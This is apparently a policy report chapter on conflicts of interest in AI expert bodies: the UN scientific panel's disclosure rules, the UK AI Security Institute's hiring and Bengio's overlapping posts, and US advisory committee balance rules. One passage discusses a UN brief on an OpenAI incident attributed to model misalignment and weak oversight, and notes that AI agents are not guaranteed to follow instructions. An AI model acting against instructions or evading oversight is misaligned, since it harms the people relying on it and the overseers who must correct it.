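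Donations can also pay for a lot of work. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. But a grant that large makes an evaluator dependent on the donor, who may not give another.

METR's pilot suggests that access deserves more attention than money. METR took no payment from the four companies but still made concessions to keep their cooperation, so a public fund alone would probably have changed little. A regulator that paid the evaluators and also ordered providers to admit them would remove most of the companies' leverage, but the evaluators would then depend on the regulator. METR already has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and two METR staff members advise the Office as panel members. An evaluator in that position might hesitate to report that the Office had missed something.

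## The United Nations panel, which admits company employees

The United Nations allows employees of AI companies to sit on its expert panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including a director at Google DeepMind and a research director at Meta. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but no tie to a company automatically excludes them. The European Union bars providers' employees from its panel, so it would have had to turn both directors away.

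The UN panel has less power than the European one. It summarises existing research for governments in a yearly report and can add short briefs on subjects it chooses. It cannot demand a provider's documents or trigger an investigation, and the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel stresses that it is "not a regulatory body".

### How the disclosure rule took shape

While governments were still negotiating, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a stricter design in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A core committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft the annual report. Four working groups of the same size could each include up to three experts with industry ties, or 15% to 20% of the seats.

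The General Assembly, in which all UN member states vote, instead created a single body in resolution 79/325. Its rule on disclosing conflicts of interest became stricter during the negotiations. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* only "encourages" candidates to disclose conflicts. The 17 July draft "requires" them to, and the adopted text kept that word.

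| | June draft | 17 July draft | Adopted on 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by candidates | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Conflicts covered | "All actual, potential and perceived" | "All" | "All" |
| Most members from one employer | No limit | Two | Two |
| Most members of one nationality | No limit | No limit | Two |
| UN employees | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Governments' nominations | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
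| Donations to the panel | No duty to publish | Public | Public |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal ties that might sway a candidate's judgement. Members must keep their disclosures current after appointment. The resolution also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and bars anyone who works for the UN.

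The UN is therefore the only employer whose staff the resolution excludes. The limit of two members per affiliation stops one company from dominating the panel, but it does not cap the total number from industry. Under this rule, twenty companies with two employees each could have filled all 40 seats.

The rule also became narrower when it became compulsory. "All conflicts" presumably includes potential ones, since the resolution mentions interests that "may" affect impartiality. But a candidate could reasonably omit a tie that looks bad but could not influence her. The June draft would have covered such a tie as a perceived conflict. Many indirect ties fit this description, such as a grant from a foundation that owns shares in an AI company.

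The resolution requires donations to the panel to be public but has no similar requirement for members' declarations. Candidates submit these with their nominations, and the resolution does not specify who reads them or what should happen if one reveals a serious conflict.

### Selection from 2,600 applicants

The UN's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 per seat. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to the UN's account, officials looked first for outstanding expertise, and then for a mix of disciplines, regions, genders and levels of development. The account does not cover how they assessed the declarations.

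Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported that the list of members included Joëlle Barral, a senior director for research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Guterres said that all members would serve in their personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution". Barral and Tadesse agreed to serve in that role, but they still work for companies whose products the panel assesses.

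Tony Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence with these members on it. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists a fifth company employee, from the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own language models.

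| Member | Employer | Work, according to the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | AI research and healthcare; expert in imaging and robotics |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce, also Stanford University | AI agents, generative AI and trust |
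| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | AI governance; chairs Russia's AI ethics commission |

Several others have founded companies or help run them. Román Orús is chief science officer of Multiverse Computing, Awa Bousso Dramé runs CoastGIS, and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner at the AI services firm Ghamut. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a research laboratory. If the five employees and the three current executives (Orús, Dramé and Alhanai) count as industry members, industry has a fifth of the seats, about the share Morse and colleagues would have allowed in the working groups.

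With 65 applicants per seat, the UN could have filled the panel without company employees. The best reason to appoint them would be their inside knowledge of frontier models, but gaining that knowledge does not seem to have been the UN's main aim. Nickel is the only one of the five whose UN biography mentions frontier AI. Barral probably also knows a lot about how Google develops its models, while Tadesse's work is closer to the panel's interest in health and development. No member lists a job at OpenAI or Anthropic. The UN therefore accepted the appearance of industry influence but gained only part of the knowledge that could have justified these appointments.

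### What company members have added

The panel publishes its findings collectively, which makes it hard to trace any member's contribution. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Members wrote the first report in about a month and a half, according to Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio.

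Although employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta endorsed its findings, at least in broad terms, the report does not read like industry advocacy. It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also warns that a few firms and countries hold most of the power to develop AI, and that capabilities are advancing faster than risk management in ways that could be catastrophic.

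It is harder to know what the report would have contained without the five company employees. At a United Nations briefing on 1 July, Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because getting 40 scientists to agree pushes a text towards the centre. Suppose 35 members want to call a safeguard unreliable and the five company employees disagree. The five would lose a majority vote, but they could insist on softer wording if every member had to agree. "Broad consensus" falls somewhere between majority vote and unanimity, and outsiders cannot tell where.

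A day after the panel published its September brief on the OpenAI incident, *Facts Over Fear* (2026), an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle that named both Barral and Bengio, reported that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI. Google has an obvious interest in a calmer debate, so a call for calm from a panel that includes a Google director invites suspicion. But many scientists with no company ties also think predictions of human extinction are far-fetched, and the panel's brief acknowledged their view.

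Barral's job matters more for judging specific claims about Google. The report's summary cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system, as an example of how AI helps science. Any competent panel would probably have chosen the same example. The bibliography also lists an article on the high diagnostic accuracy of a health assistant built on GigaChat, a Sberbank model much less famous than AlphaFold. Neither example shows that Barral or Neznamov influenced the text. A published rule barring members from drafting or reviewing passages about their employers' products would make the question of influence easy to answer.

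The same applies to members' own research. The bibliography includes work by panel members Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf, Sonia Livingstone and Bilal Mateen. Leading researchers can hardly review their field without citing themselves, so banning self-citation would be silly. But a scientist who has spent years on a subject has a professional interest in it being seen as important, and someone else should decide how much space it gets.

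### Whether an advisory role justifies a looser rule

Some of the usual reasons for excluding company employees hardly apply to the UN panel. It mostly reviews published research, so a Google employee on the panel learns few of OpenAI's secrets, and other researchers can check the panel's sources. It also imposes no fines, so a provider has little ground for the kind of legal challenge that overturned the EU's decision on Hopveus.

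But the panel can do harm even without the power to enforce anything. Guterres wants it to be an "authoritative reference point", yet many of the governments that read its work cannot check it, because most countries, according to the report, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Without a testing institute of their own to notice when the panel understates a risk, these governments may adopt its view, so bias would do the most damage in the countries that most need the panel.

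Companies can also be heard without seats on the panel. In July, according to Common Dreams, the UN and its telecommunications agency launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission, with the chief executive of Salesforce as a co-chair and the chief executive of Amazon among its members. Salesforce therefore has its chief scientist on the panel, which assesses the evidence and must be impartial, and its chief executive on the commission, which does not have to be impartial and can argue for the company's interests.

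The brief on the OpenAI incident brought the panel closer to a regulator's work, because it judged a particular event at a named company. Microsoft, Tadesse's employer, is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with OpenAI. The looser rule is easier to defend for a survey of the whole field, where each company is one of many, than for a brief about one company. The panel could have asked its members from Microsoft, Google and Meta to answer technical questions and leave the drafting to others.

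Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief was too lenient on OpenAI. They say it treated a failure of secure design and oversight as a mysterious fault in the model, and favored technical fixes over legal liability. They think a company's misconduct is reason enough to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

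Their criticism is partly fair. The brief explains that the models' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices", and it discusses liability, including the difficulty of proving who caused a harm, but the critics say most of it is about alignment and technical controls. Blaming the technology rather than the companies suits every developer, so recusing only people with ties to OpenAI would not have removed the conflict of interest. However, the critics do not show that company employees chose this emphasis. Bengio has worked on the alignment of AI agents for years, and the panel may have taken up the subject because he and others think it is important.

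### Evidence that comes from the companies

The same critics had raised a broader objection in July. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, but its report relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of their examples is the report's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months.

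The UN's preliminary report has a box on the dangerous hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, the box's claims rest on two Anthropic web pages and an article from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, written by someone who took part in Anthropic's programme for testing the model. Both Anthropic and the article's author had an interest in presenting the model as impressive or the programme as worthwhile.

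Excluding company employees would not have solved this problem, since nobody on the panel works for Anthropic. An entirely academic panel would have found the same three sources, because few outsiders had used the model. Ressa similarly said at the July briefing that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and everyone else gets "what they choose to share".

The panel could handle such evidence better without any new access. It could state beside each important claim whether the developer, a paid evaluator or an unconnected researcher produced the evidence, and give less weight to results that nobody else has reproduced. An insider could help, for example by explaining which conditions a company tends to leave out when it reports a test. Barral or Nickel would be more useful doing this than representing "the private sector" in general.

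### When the money comes from a philanthropist

In late September, four days after the brief on OpenAI appeared, Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". That acknowledgement does not mean any donor changed a finding.

The panel also has donors. Its report acknowledges support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and from the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as a private fund whose wealth came from the technology sector. The UN says the panel could not have done its work without these donors. Tucker and colleagues noted in July that the report gives no amounts or conditions, does not distinguish money from other support, and includes no declarations of members' interests. They add that none of this is evidence of capture.

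Whether philanthropic money creates a serious conflict depends on how a company's fortunes could affect the expert. Suppose a foundation with $1 billion gives away 5% of it each year, including $2 million to a panel member's laboratory. The foundation has invested part of its money in one AI company, and a critical report from the panel cuts that company's value by 2%.

| | Foundation with 5% of its money in the company | Foundation with 80% of its money in the company |
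|---|---|---|
| The foundation's loss | $1 million | $16 million |
| The laboratory's yearly loss if all grants shrink equally | $2,000 | $32,000 |
| The laboratory's yearly loss if the foundation ends the grant | $2 million | $2 million |

In either case, the fall in the company's value hardly affects the laboratory, but the donor might take offence and end the grant. A regulator should therefore ask how much of the laboratory's budget comes from the foundation, when the grant is up for renewal, and whether the investor personally decides who gets it. A small grant from a foundation with a diversified portfolio and professional staff is little reason for concern. A researcher who gets most of their salary from one living donor with a large stake in Anthropic is close to being on the company's payroll.

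It is also hard to predict how such money would bias an expert. An investor in Anthropic might welcome a harsh brief about OpenAI. Some donors who made money from AI also pay for research on its dangers, and their grantees may feel pressure to sound alarmed. An employee's interest is usually easier to guess, so colleagues can more easily allow for it.

A ban on all such ties would exclude many people, including some of the panel's critics. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published both articles by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed under the July article that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Tucker and colleagues disclosed that the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation support their laboratory, and that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Such disclosures are short and let readers judge for themselves, and the UN could reasonably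 ask panel members to publish similar ones.

### The climate panel's confidential declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare how openly three international scientific bodies handle members' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes each member's form in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), on which the UN partly modelled its AI panel, keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

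Confidentiality has some advantages. An expert may be more willing to disclose a spouse's salary or a job offer she is considering to a committee than to the public. The committee can also apply the same standard to everyone, while the press tends to focus on famous members.

Outsiders cannot correct a false or incomplete form. If a member forgets a grant that passed through a foundation, the committee may never find out, whereas a journalist who could read the form might notice the omission within a day. In a small field, the committee may also consist of people who know the member well or receive money from the same donors.

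The UN could combine the two approaches by publishing the names of the organisations a member has ties to and giving the committee the amounts and family details in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer full, itemised publication, along with a standing committee and recusal rules. Their case is strong because the UN's AI panel admits company employees, so readers need this information more than they do for the European Union's panel, which excludes them. The EU still publishes its panel members' declarations, and in July less information was available about the UN's members.

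Resolution 79/325 did not settle how the AI panel should adopt its rules, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. Oweke says the task therefore falls to the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, who would decide how to treat their own conflicts of interest as well as everyone else's. In the IPCC, according to Oweke, a plenary of all member governments decides conflict-of-interest policy and other procedures.

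### Independence from governments

Governments agreed fairly easily that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but had more trouble agreeing on its independence from governments. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a larger role in choosing experts and some link through which states could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Under the adopted resolution, governments' nominations receive "due consideration", a phrase that was in the June draft but not the July one.

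The IPCC gives governments far more power. They approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider a more serious threat to its independence than funding. Morse and colleagues proposed a similar role for governments in an AI panel. A council of 40 states could have amended the panel's report by a two-thirds vote (27 votes) and would have had to approve the final text. This design would have protected the panel from companies better than the adopted one does, but it would have given less protection from governments.

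The AI panel's findings do not go through any UN review or approval. Bengio defended this at the July briefing by pointing to the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary, and said that the panel leaves policy to a separate meeting of governments. The arrangement is also much faster than the IPCC's, whose assessments take six or seven years, too long to be useful for frontier models. But governments have not committed themselves to the panel's findings and can more easily ignore them.

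Members have nonetheless promised not to seek or accept instructions from "any Government or other source". This promise helps if a minister or an employer tries to dictate what a member writes. It does much less about interests that can influence a member without any instruction, such as a salary or the hope of keeping a public post. Neznamov chairs a national AI commission in Russia, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy while Japan helps fund the panel. Under the resolution, members are to disclose such ties, just as they are to disclose jobs at Google or Microsoft.

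The UN's own bureaucracy could also influence the panel. UN agencies compete for money and for control of AI policy, Oweke says, and governments did not want to give the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The people who help draft and edit the reports answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation, because the coordinating office has its own policy aims. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report.

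The General Assembly appointed the members over the objection of the United States. Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" that would let all countries take part on an equal footing, Euronews (2026) reported. American opposition does not make the panel less independent, and two of its members are American academics. But most of the companies the panel needs to understand are American, and it cannot make them share information. Without the US government's help, the panel will depend on what the companies publish and what their employees are willing and free to tell it.

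## The United Kingdom: hiring experts into government and relying on a few prominent advisers

The British government has responded to the shortage of independent experts by hiring specialists as civil servants, including some who worked for AI providers. It has also relied heavily on a few prominent outside advisers, especially Yoshua Bengio.

### Turning insiders into civil servants

The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before their release, and studies how to make them safer. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, nearly three times as many people as in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of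 Oxford.

The civil service normally fills jobs through open competition, but AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can make exceptions. After the Institute approached it in 2024, the commission let the Institute hire a small number of people without open competition, and later raised the limit. In return, the Institute gives candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and reports regularly to the commission, which publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. These safeguards make favouritism less likely, but they do little about candidates' ties to providers.

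According to AISI's *Careers*, most offers for technical jobs fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including a "technical talent allowance" on top of the base salary. The government pays a further 28.97% of the base salary into a pension. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) think the Institute has attracted top technical talent, although they note that private companies pay more. One attraction may be that its staff can test unreleased models from several companies, while a company's employees usually see only that company's models.

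Other obstacles have little to do with pay. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that slow security clearance can keep experts who are new to the country from sharing what they know in classified settings. The Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but the highest level of clearance usually requires ten years of residence. An American engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a model could therefore be unable to attend the meeting where officials decide how to respond.

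### Shares and secondments

The Institute's best-documented conflict-of-interest rules are those for its chair, Ian Hogarth. When Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of the taskforce that became the Institute in June 2023, he owned shares in four companies directly within its scope. He sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, according to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the Institute's parent department. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share what he learned in the role with his outside businesses.

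He sold the shares at their value when he became chair. A holding worth £1 million in June 2023 and £3 million at the time of sale would have brought him £1 million. The fixed price removed his financial interest in the companies' success from his first day as chair, however long the sales took. He kept his shares in the fourth company, Stability AI, but arranged to make no personal gain from them.

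The Stability AI arrangement could also help with former employees who own shares they cannot sell. They could keep the shares but give up the profit, so the government would not have to choose between excluding them and tolerating the conflict. But a successful investor can afford this more easily than an engineer who has just taken a large pay cut. A milder version would let staff keep the value the shares had on the day they joined the government and give up only later gains.

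Munby (2023), then the department's most senior official, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce followed the same conflict procedures as the rest of the department. Ordinary staff with shares in a provider therefore came under the department's general policy. Munby refused to publish the agreement with Hogarth because it was commercially sensitive, although the department later published its main terms. The government disbanded the department in July 2026 (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

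The Institute also takes people on secondment, meaning on temporary loan from another organisation. A secondee normally stays on the home employer's staff and expects to return. This is fairly harmless if the employer is a university, but a secondee from a provider has a current conflict of interest as serious as any employee's, and the European Union's rule would keep them off its panel.

### The job after government

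Munby says the civil service's standard business appointment rules apply when staff leave. These let the government attach conditions to a new job, such as a waiting period or a temporary ban on lobbying. Departments use hiring exceptions to bring in specialists for a fixed period, so many of them know from the start that they will need another job. Providers are likely to make the best offers.

Some departures cause little concern. Leung gave up her full-time posts in September 2026 for personal reasons and became the Institute's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving has also left his post as chief scientist.

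Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused far more trouble. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate public body that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. According to the science minister, McDonald (2026), officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could stay on as chair if he recused himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company.

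The public learned of the job on 2 September. Two days later, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the combination of roles "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The terms had satisfied officials, but Clifford decided to step down on 6 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The committee's chair thought that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

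The terms for Clifford's last two months also barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic. He had to withdraw from any discussion that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly, and ARIA had to report to the government every fortnight. The committee had asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to resolve. McDonald named no such case in his reply, but he has asked officials to consider stronger procedures.

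Hiring insiders therefore removes much of the conflict of interest while they work for the government, but some of it remains because they may want jobs in industry afterwards. A tester who hopes to join a provider may be tempted to go easy on it. But providers also want to hire people who are good at finding flaws, so a tester may improve her prospects by finding many. The Institute's tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The temptation is probably greater for officials who decide policy, because a company has less reason to be impressed by a policy that costs it money.

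Trade secrets are a clearer problem, since a tester who joins a provider brings knowledge of its rivals' unreleased models. A waiting period works well because that knowledge soon goes out of date. It does more harm when people enter government, because the regulator loses the knowledge it wanted, whereas people who leave would stop helping the regulator anyway.

The government could make the waiting period fairer by paying people during it. If 20 people (an invented number) left for providers each year and each received half of a £145,000 annual salary, the bill would be £1.45 million a year before pension costs. That seems cheap if it persuades good candidates to accept the rule.

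### Access that depends on goodwill

The Institute's staff are publicly paid but have no legal power to make a company show them a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the frontier companies to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Institute regained access after 17 days. Outside testers seldom get a model more than a few weeks before launch, so a delay that long could use up most of their testing time.

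The Institute therefore has some of the same reasons as METR to avoid offending the companies it tests. Anthropic also backs the Institute's Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and contributes computing resources to it, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A law requiring companies to give the Institute access would make it less dependent on their goodwill, but might not help if the US government told the companies to refuse.

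Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the Institute should do more than test unreleased models, for instance by helping British firms that check AI systems. This would make it less vulnerable to another loss of access. But if its staff tested fewer unreleased models, they would gradually lose the experience that makes them more useful than outside academics.

Parliament can also find it hard to reach experts who work inside government. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the Institute had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee had requested, and had then proposed a date when members were unavailable. Parliament would find it easier to question an outside panel that published its membership and minutes.

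### Bengio's posts

Governments seeking outside advice often turn to the same few people. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines the case of Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

| Post | Dates | What it allows him to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the International AI Safety Report, for the UK government | Last documented term ended in March 2026 | Set the report's scope, choose its writers and manage the drafting |
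| Adviser to the Institute's Alignment Project | Named in July 2025 | Help guide the direction of its research |
| Member of the EU's Scientific Panel | Since June 2026 | Cast one of 60 votes, and serve as rapporteur |
| Co-chair of the UN's scientific panel | Since March 2026 | Lead the panel with Maria Ressa |
| Canadian government adviser | Federal advisory roles since 2019 | Chair the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute |

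He also sits on the AI Security Institute's advisory board. None of these posts makes him an employee of a provider, so rules against industry ties hardly apply to his holding them all. Kahl asks what each post lets him do and whether anyone has considered how the posts affect one another.

### The International AI Safety Report

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on the risks of advanced AI, appeared in January 2025. The government's notice on the report's procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), describes an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The panel advises the chair, who tries to build a consensus. The report should explain where and why experts disagree, and can note dissenting views if the disagreement persists.

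Companies have no seats on that panel. Their researchers can review drafts but do not control the text, because the chair picks the writers and manages the drafting. A reviewer from Google can point out that a claim about model training is out of date but cannot insist on a softer conclusion about Google. This arrangement resembles the hearing expert's role and keeps much of the benefit of inside knowledge.

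It works less well if the writers cannot tell a correction from a self-serving objection. Suppose a company's reviewer says that a published attack no longer works on its models. If the writers cannot check, they must either repeat a possibly outdated warning or take the company's word. They could at least attribute the claim to the company. Publishing reviewers' comments with the writers' replies would also let outsiders see which companies asked for changes and which changes they got.

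The choice of chair matters because the chair has power over the text. According to DSIT's April 2025 procurement notice, *International Resource* (2025), ministers appointed Bengio directly. In the notice, DSIT announced that it would pay Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, £720,000 without competition. Mila would hire and pay the report's writers and other staff. DSIT confirmed the award in May, for work until March 2026. Mila had already helped to deliver the interim report and the first full edition.

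The department's main reason was that the writers had to answer to Bengio, and that only a contract with "Yoshua's organisation" would link them to him directly. It also cited Mila's large concentration of deep learning researchers, which is a sensible reason for a job that needed specialists within weeks. The main reason is weaker, because another university could have employed the writers under contracts that put Bengio in charge of their work. It is also somewhat circular, since the government had chosen Bengio and then used that choice to rule out Mila's competitors.

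The arrangement may also have made dissent harder. The rule on noting dissent protected a writer only if she was willing to record her disagreement with the chair, who had selected her and founded the institute that paid her.

British procurement law requires the department to assess conflicts of interest, and the April notice records that it did. According to Kahl, when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that the assessment existed, and did not say whether a summary would follow. Outsiders therefore know that officials considered conflicts, but not which ones they found or what they did about them.

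### The grant to LawZero

The Alignment Project had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects. Bengio leads one of them at his non-profit, LawZero, and also advises the programme. In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how much LawZero had received, what role the advisory board played in funding decisions, and how its members had declared and managed their interests.

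The government answered the first two parts, according to Kahl. LawZero has a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads. The money goes to the organisation, not to Bengio. The advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The government did not include the board members' declarations or any recusals in the first round.

AISI describes a competitive process in which it shortlisted 101 of more than 800 teams, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. But the Institute judged applicants partly on how capable their teams were, which is hard to do without knowing who they are. Assessors therefore probably knew that one application came from an organisation founded by an adviser to the programme. They may have ignored this completely, but excluding the programme's advisers from the decisions does not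 guarantee that they did.

Kahl raises a second possibility, that an adviser can influence who gets money by shaping a programme's priorities, without seeing any applications. If a board persuades officials to favour a certain approach to safety, teams already working on that approach will have an advantage. The Institute published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so it matters whether officials had consulted the members beforehand, which the government has not said.

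The same concern applies to Zico Kolter, who was an OpenAI board member when he joined the advisory board. The research the programme favours could affect what regulators later demand of OpenAI. Kolter's link to a provider is closer than any of Bengio's, and the EU's rule would almost certainly have kept him off its panel.

### Who checks the combination

Kahl argues that each body checks only its own decision. Procurement officials assess a contract, grant reviewers assess applications, and ministers decide whether someone is suitable to chair a report. All of them can follow their own rules without anyone considering how the posts interact.

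For example, Bengio chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute is one of the backers of the Alignment Project, which funds LawZero, and Canada has also supported LawZero directly. A British official who checked only the advisory board's role in choosing grants would have no reason to notice these links. They do not show that Bengio influenced either country's decision, but a fuller check would have included asking whether he did.

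There is a good reply to Kahl, and he accepts much of it himself. Bengio's posts are public, and the government described LawZero as his organisation when it announced the grant. Governments have good reason to want Bengio's advice. The declarations and recusals that the Lords answer left out may well exist, and the separation between the board and the grant decisions is a real safeguard. The grant is also unlikely to matter much to LawZero, since it is less than 1% of what Canada and Germany have committed to the organisation.

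The reply is a convincing defence of Bengio but a weaker one of the government, because officials could have answered the question about recusals in a sentence without revealing anything confidential. Kahl asks only that each body consider an appointee's other posts when they bear on the job, not that anyone supervise expert appointments globally. For the Alignment Project, that would mean asking each adviser which likely applicants they lead or advise, and keeping the adviser out of discussions about priorities that would mainly benefit those applicants.

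Kahl points to the UN panel as a better example, because officials assessed members' declarations before nominating them and agreed recusals where necessary. Such checks reduce conflicts but don't eliminate them. Ahmed reported that the UN later acknowledged conflicts on that panel.

### When several panels share one adviser

Relying on one person would carry another risk even if officials managed every conflict of interest perfectly. When the same person serves on several panels, a government may take agreement between the panels as confirmation, though it partly reflects that one person's judgement.

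Suppose three panels must decide whether people can reliably monitor a new kind of model, and each is right 80% of the time. If they reach their answers separately, all three will rarely be wrong, but if they all follow a shared member who is also right 80% of the time, all three will be wrong 20% of the time.

| How the panels decide | Chance that all three are wrong | If all three agree, chance that they are right |
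|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.8% | 98% |
| Half the time separately, half the time by following the shared member | 10.4% | 86% |
| Always by following the shared member | 20% | 80% |

In the last case, three panels would provide no more assurance than one, even if a better adviser improved all their answers.

Bengio has much less control than that. He has one of sixty votes on the European panel, and the UN panel needs broad agreement among its 40 members. His influence was probably greatest on the Safety Report, where he chose the writers, and members of other panels can adopt his judgements by reading it. Even without him, the panels would share some mistakes because they rely on the same published evidence, much of it from the companies.

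Reputation can increase the overlap. When the British government appointed Bengio to chair the Safety Report, it cited his membership of a UN advisory board among his credentials. Kahl compares this to the *Matthew effect*, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for how recognition attracts more recognition. He presents the idea as speculative, since several governments could easily have come to think highly of Bengio independently.

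Panels could reduce the risk by stating which of their conclusions rest on another panel's report and which come from their own examination of the evidence. Governments could also consider which posts candidates already hold when choosing a chair. A slightly less famous scientist who doubts Bengio's views on loss of control might add more to the advice governments already receive than Bengio would in a sixth post.

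## The United States: industry advisers, balance requirements and ethics waivers

The United States allows people with a stake in AI companies to advise the federal government and tries to limit their influence by also appointing people with other interests. Advisers who are supposed to be impartial must obey a criminal law on financial conflicts, but officials can waive it.

### Balanced committees

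Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to govern the committees through which outsiders advise federal agencies. Most of their members and meetings deal with grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*, but the law also covers committees that advise regulators. The Act, as reproduced by the privacy group EPIC, requires a committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and its advice to be independent, not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest".

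The balance requirement applies to the committee as a whole, so a Google employee can serve if other members have different interests. Zenner suggested something similar for the European panel, whose rules require every member to be independent.

Members usually serve in one of two roles:

| | Representative | Special government employee |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view the member gives | That of a company, union or other group | The member's own expert judgement |
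| Must be impartial | No | Yes |
| Officials check for financial conflicts | No | Yes |
| Example | A provider's lobbyist on a committee about AI rules | A professor who judges a provider's safety evidence |

Some agencies have misused these roles. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2004 that they had appointed experts as "representatives" of their fields, so nobody reviewed them for conflicts of interest. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees executive branch ethics rules, agreed that this was wrong. Nazzaro told Congress in 2008 that some agencies had appointed most or all of their committee members this way (*Federal Advisory Committee Act*). An agency could similarly appoint a provider's engineer as a representative of "machine learning" without reviewing her for conflicts such as shares she owned.

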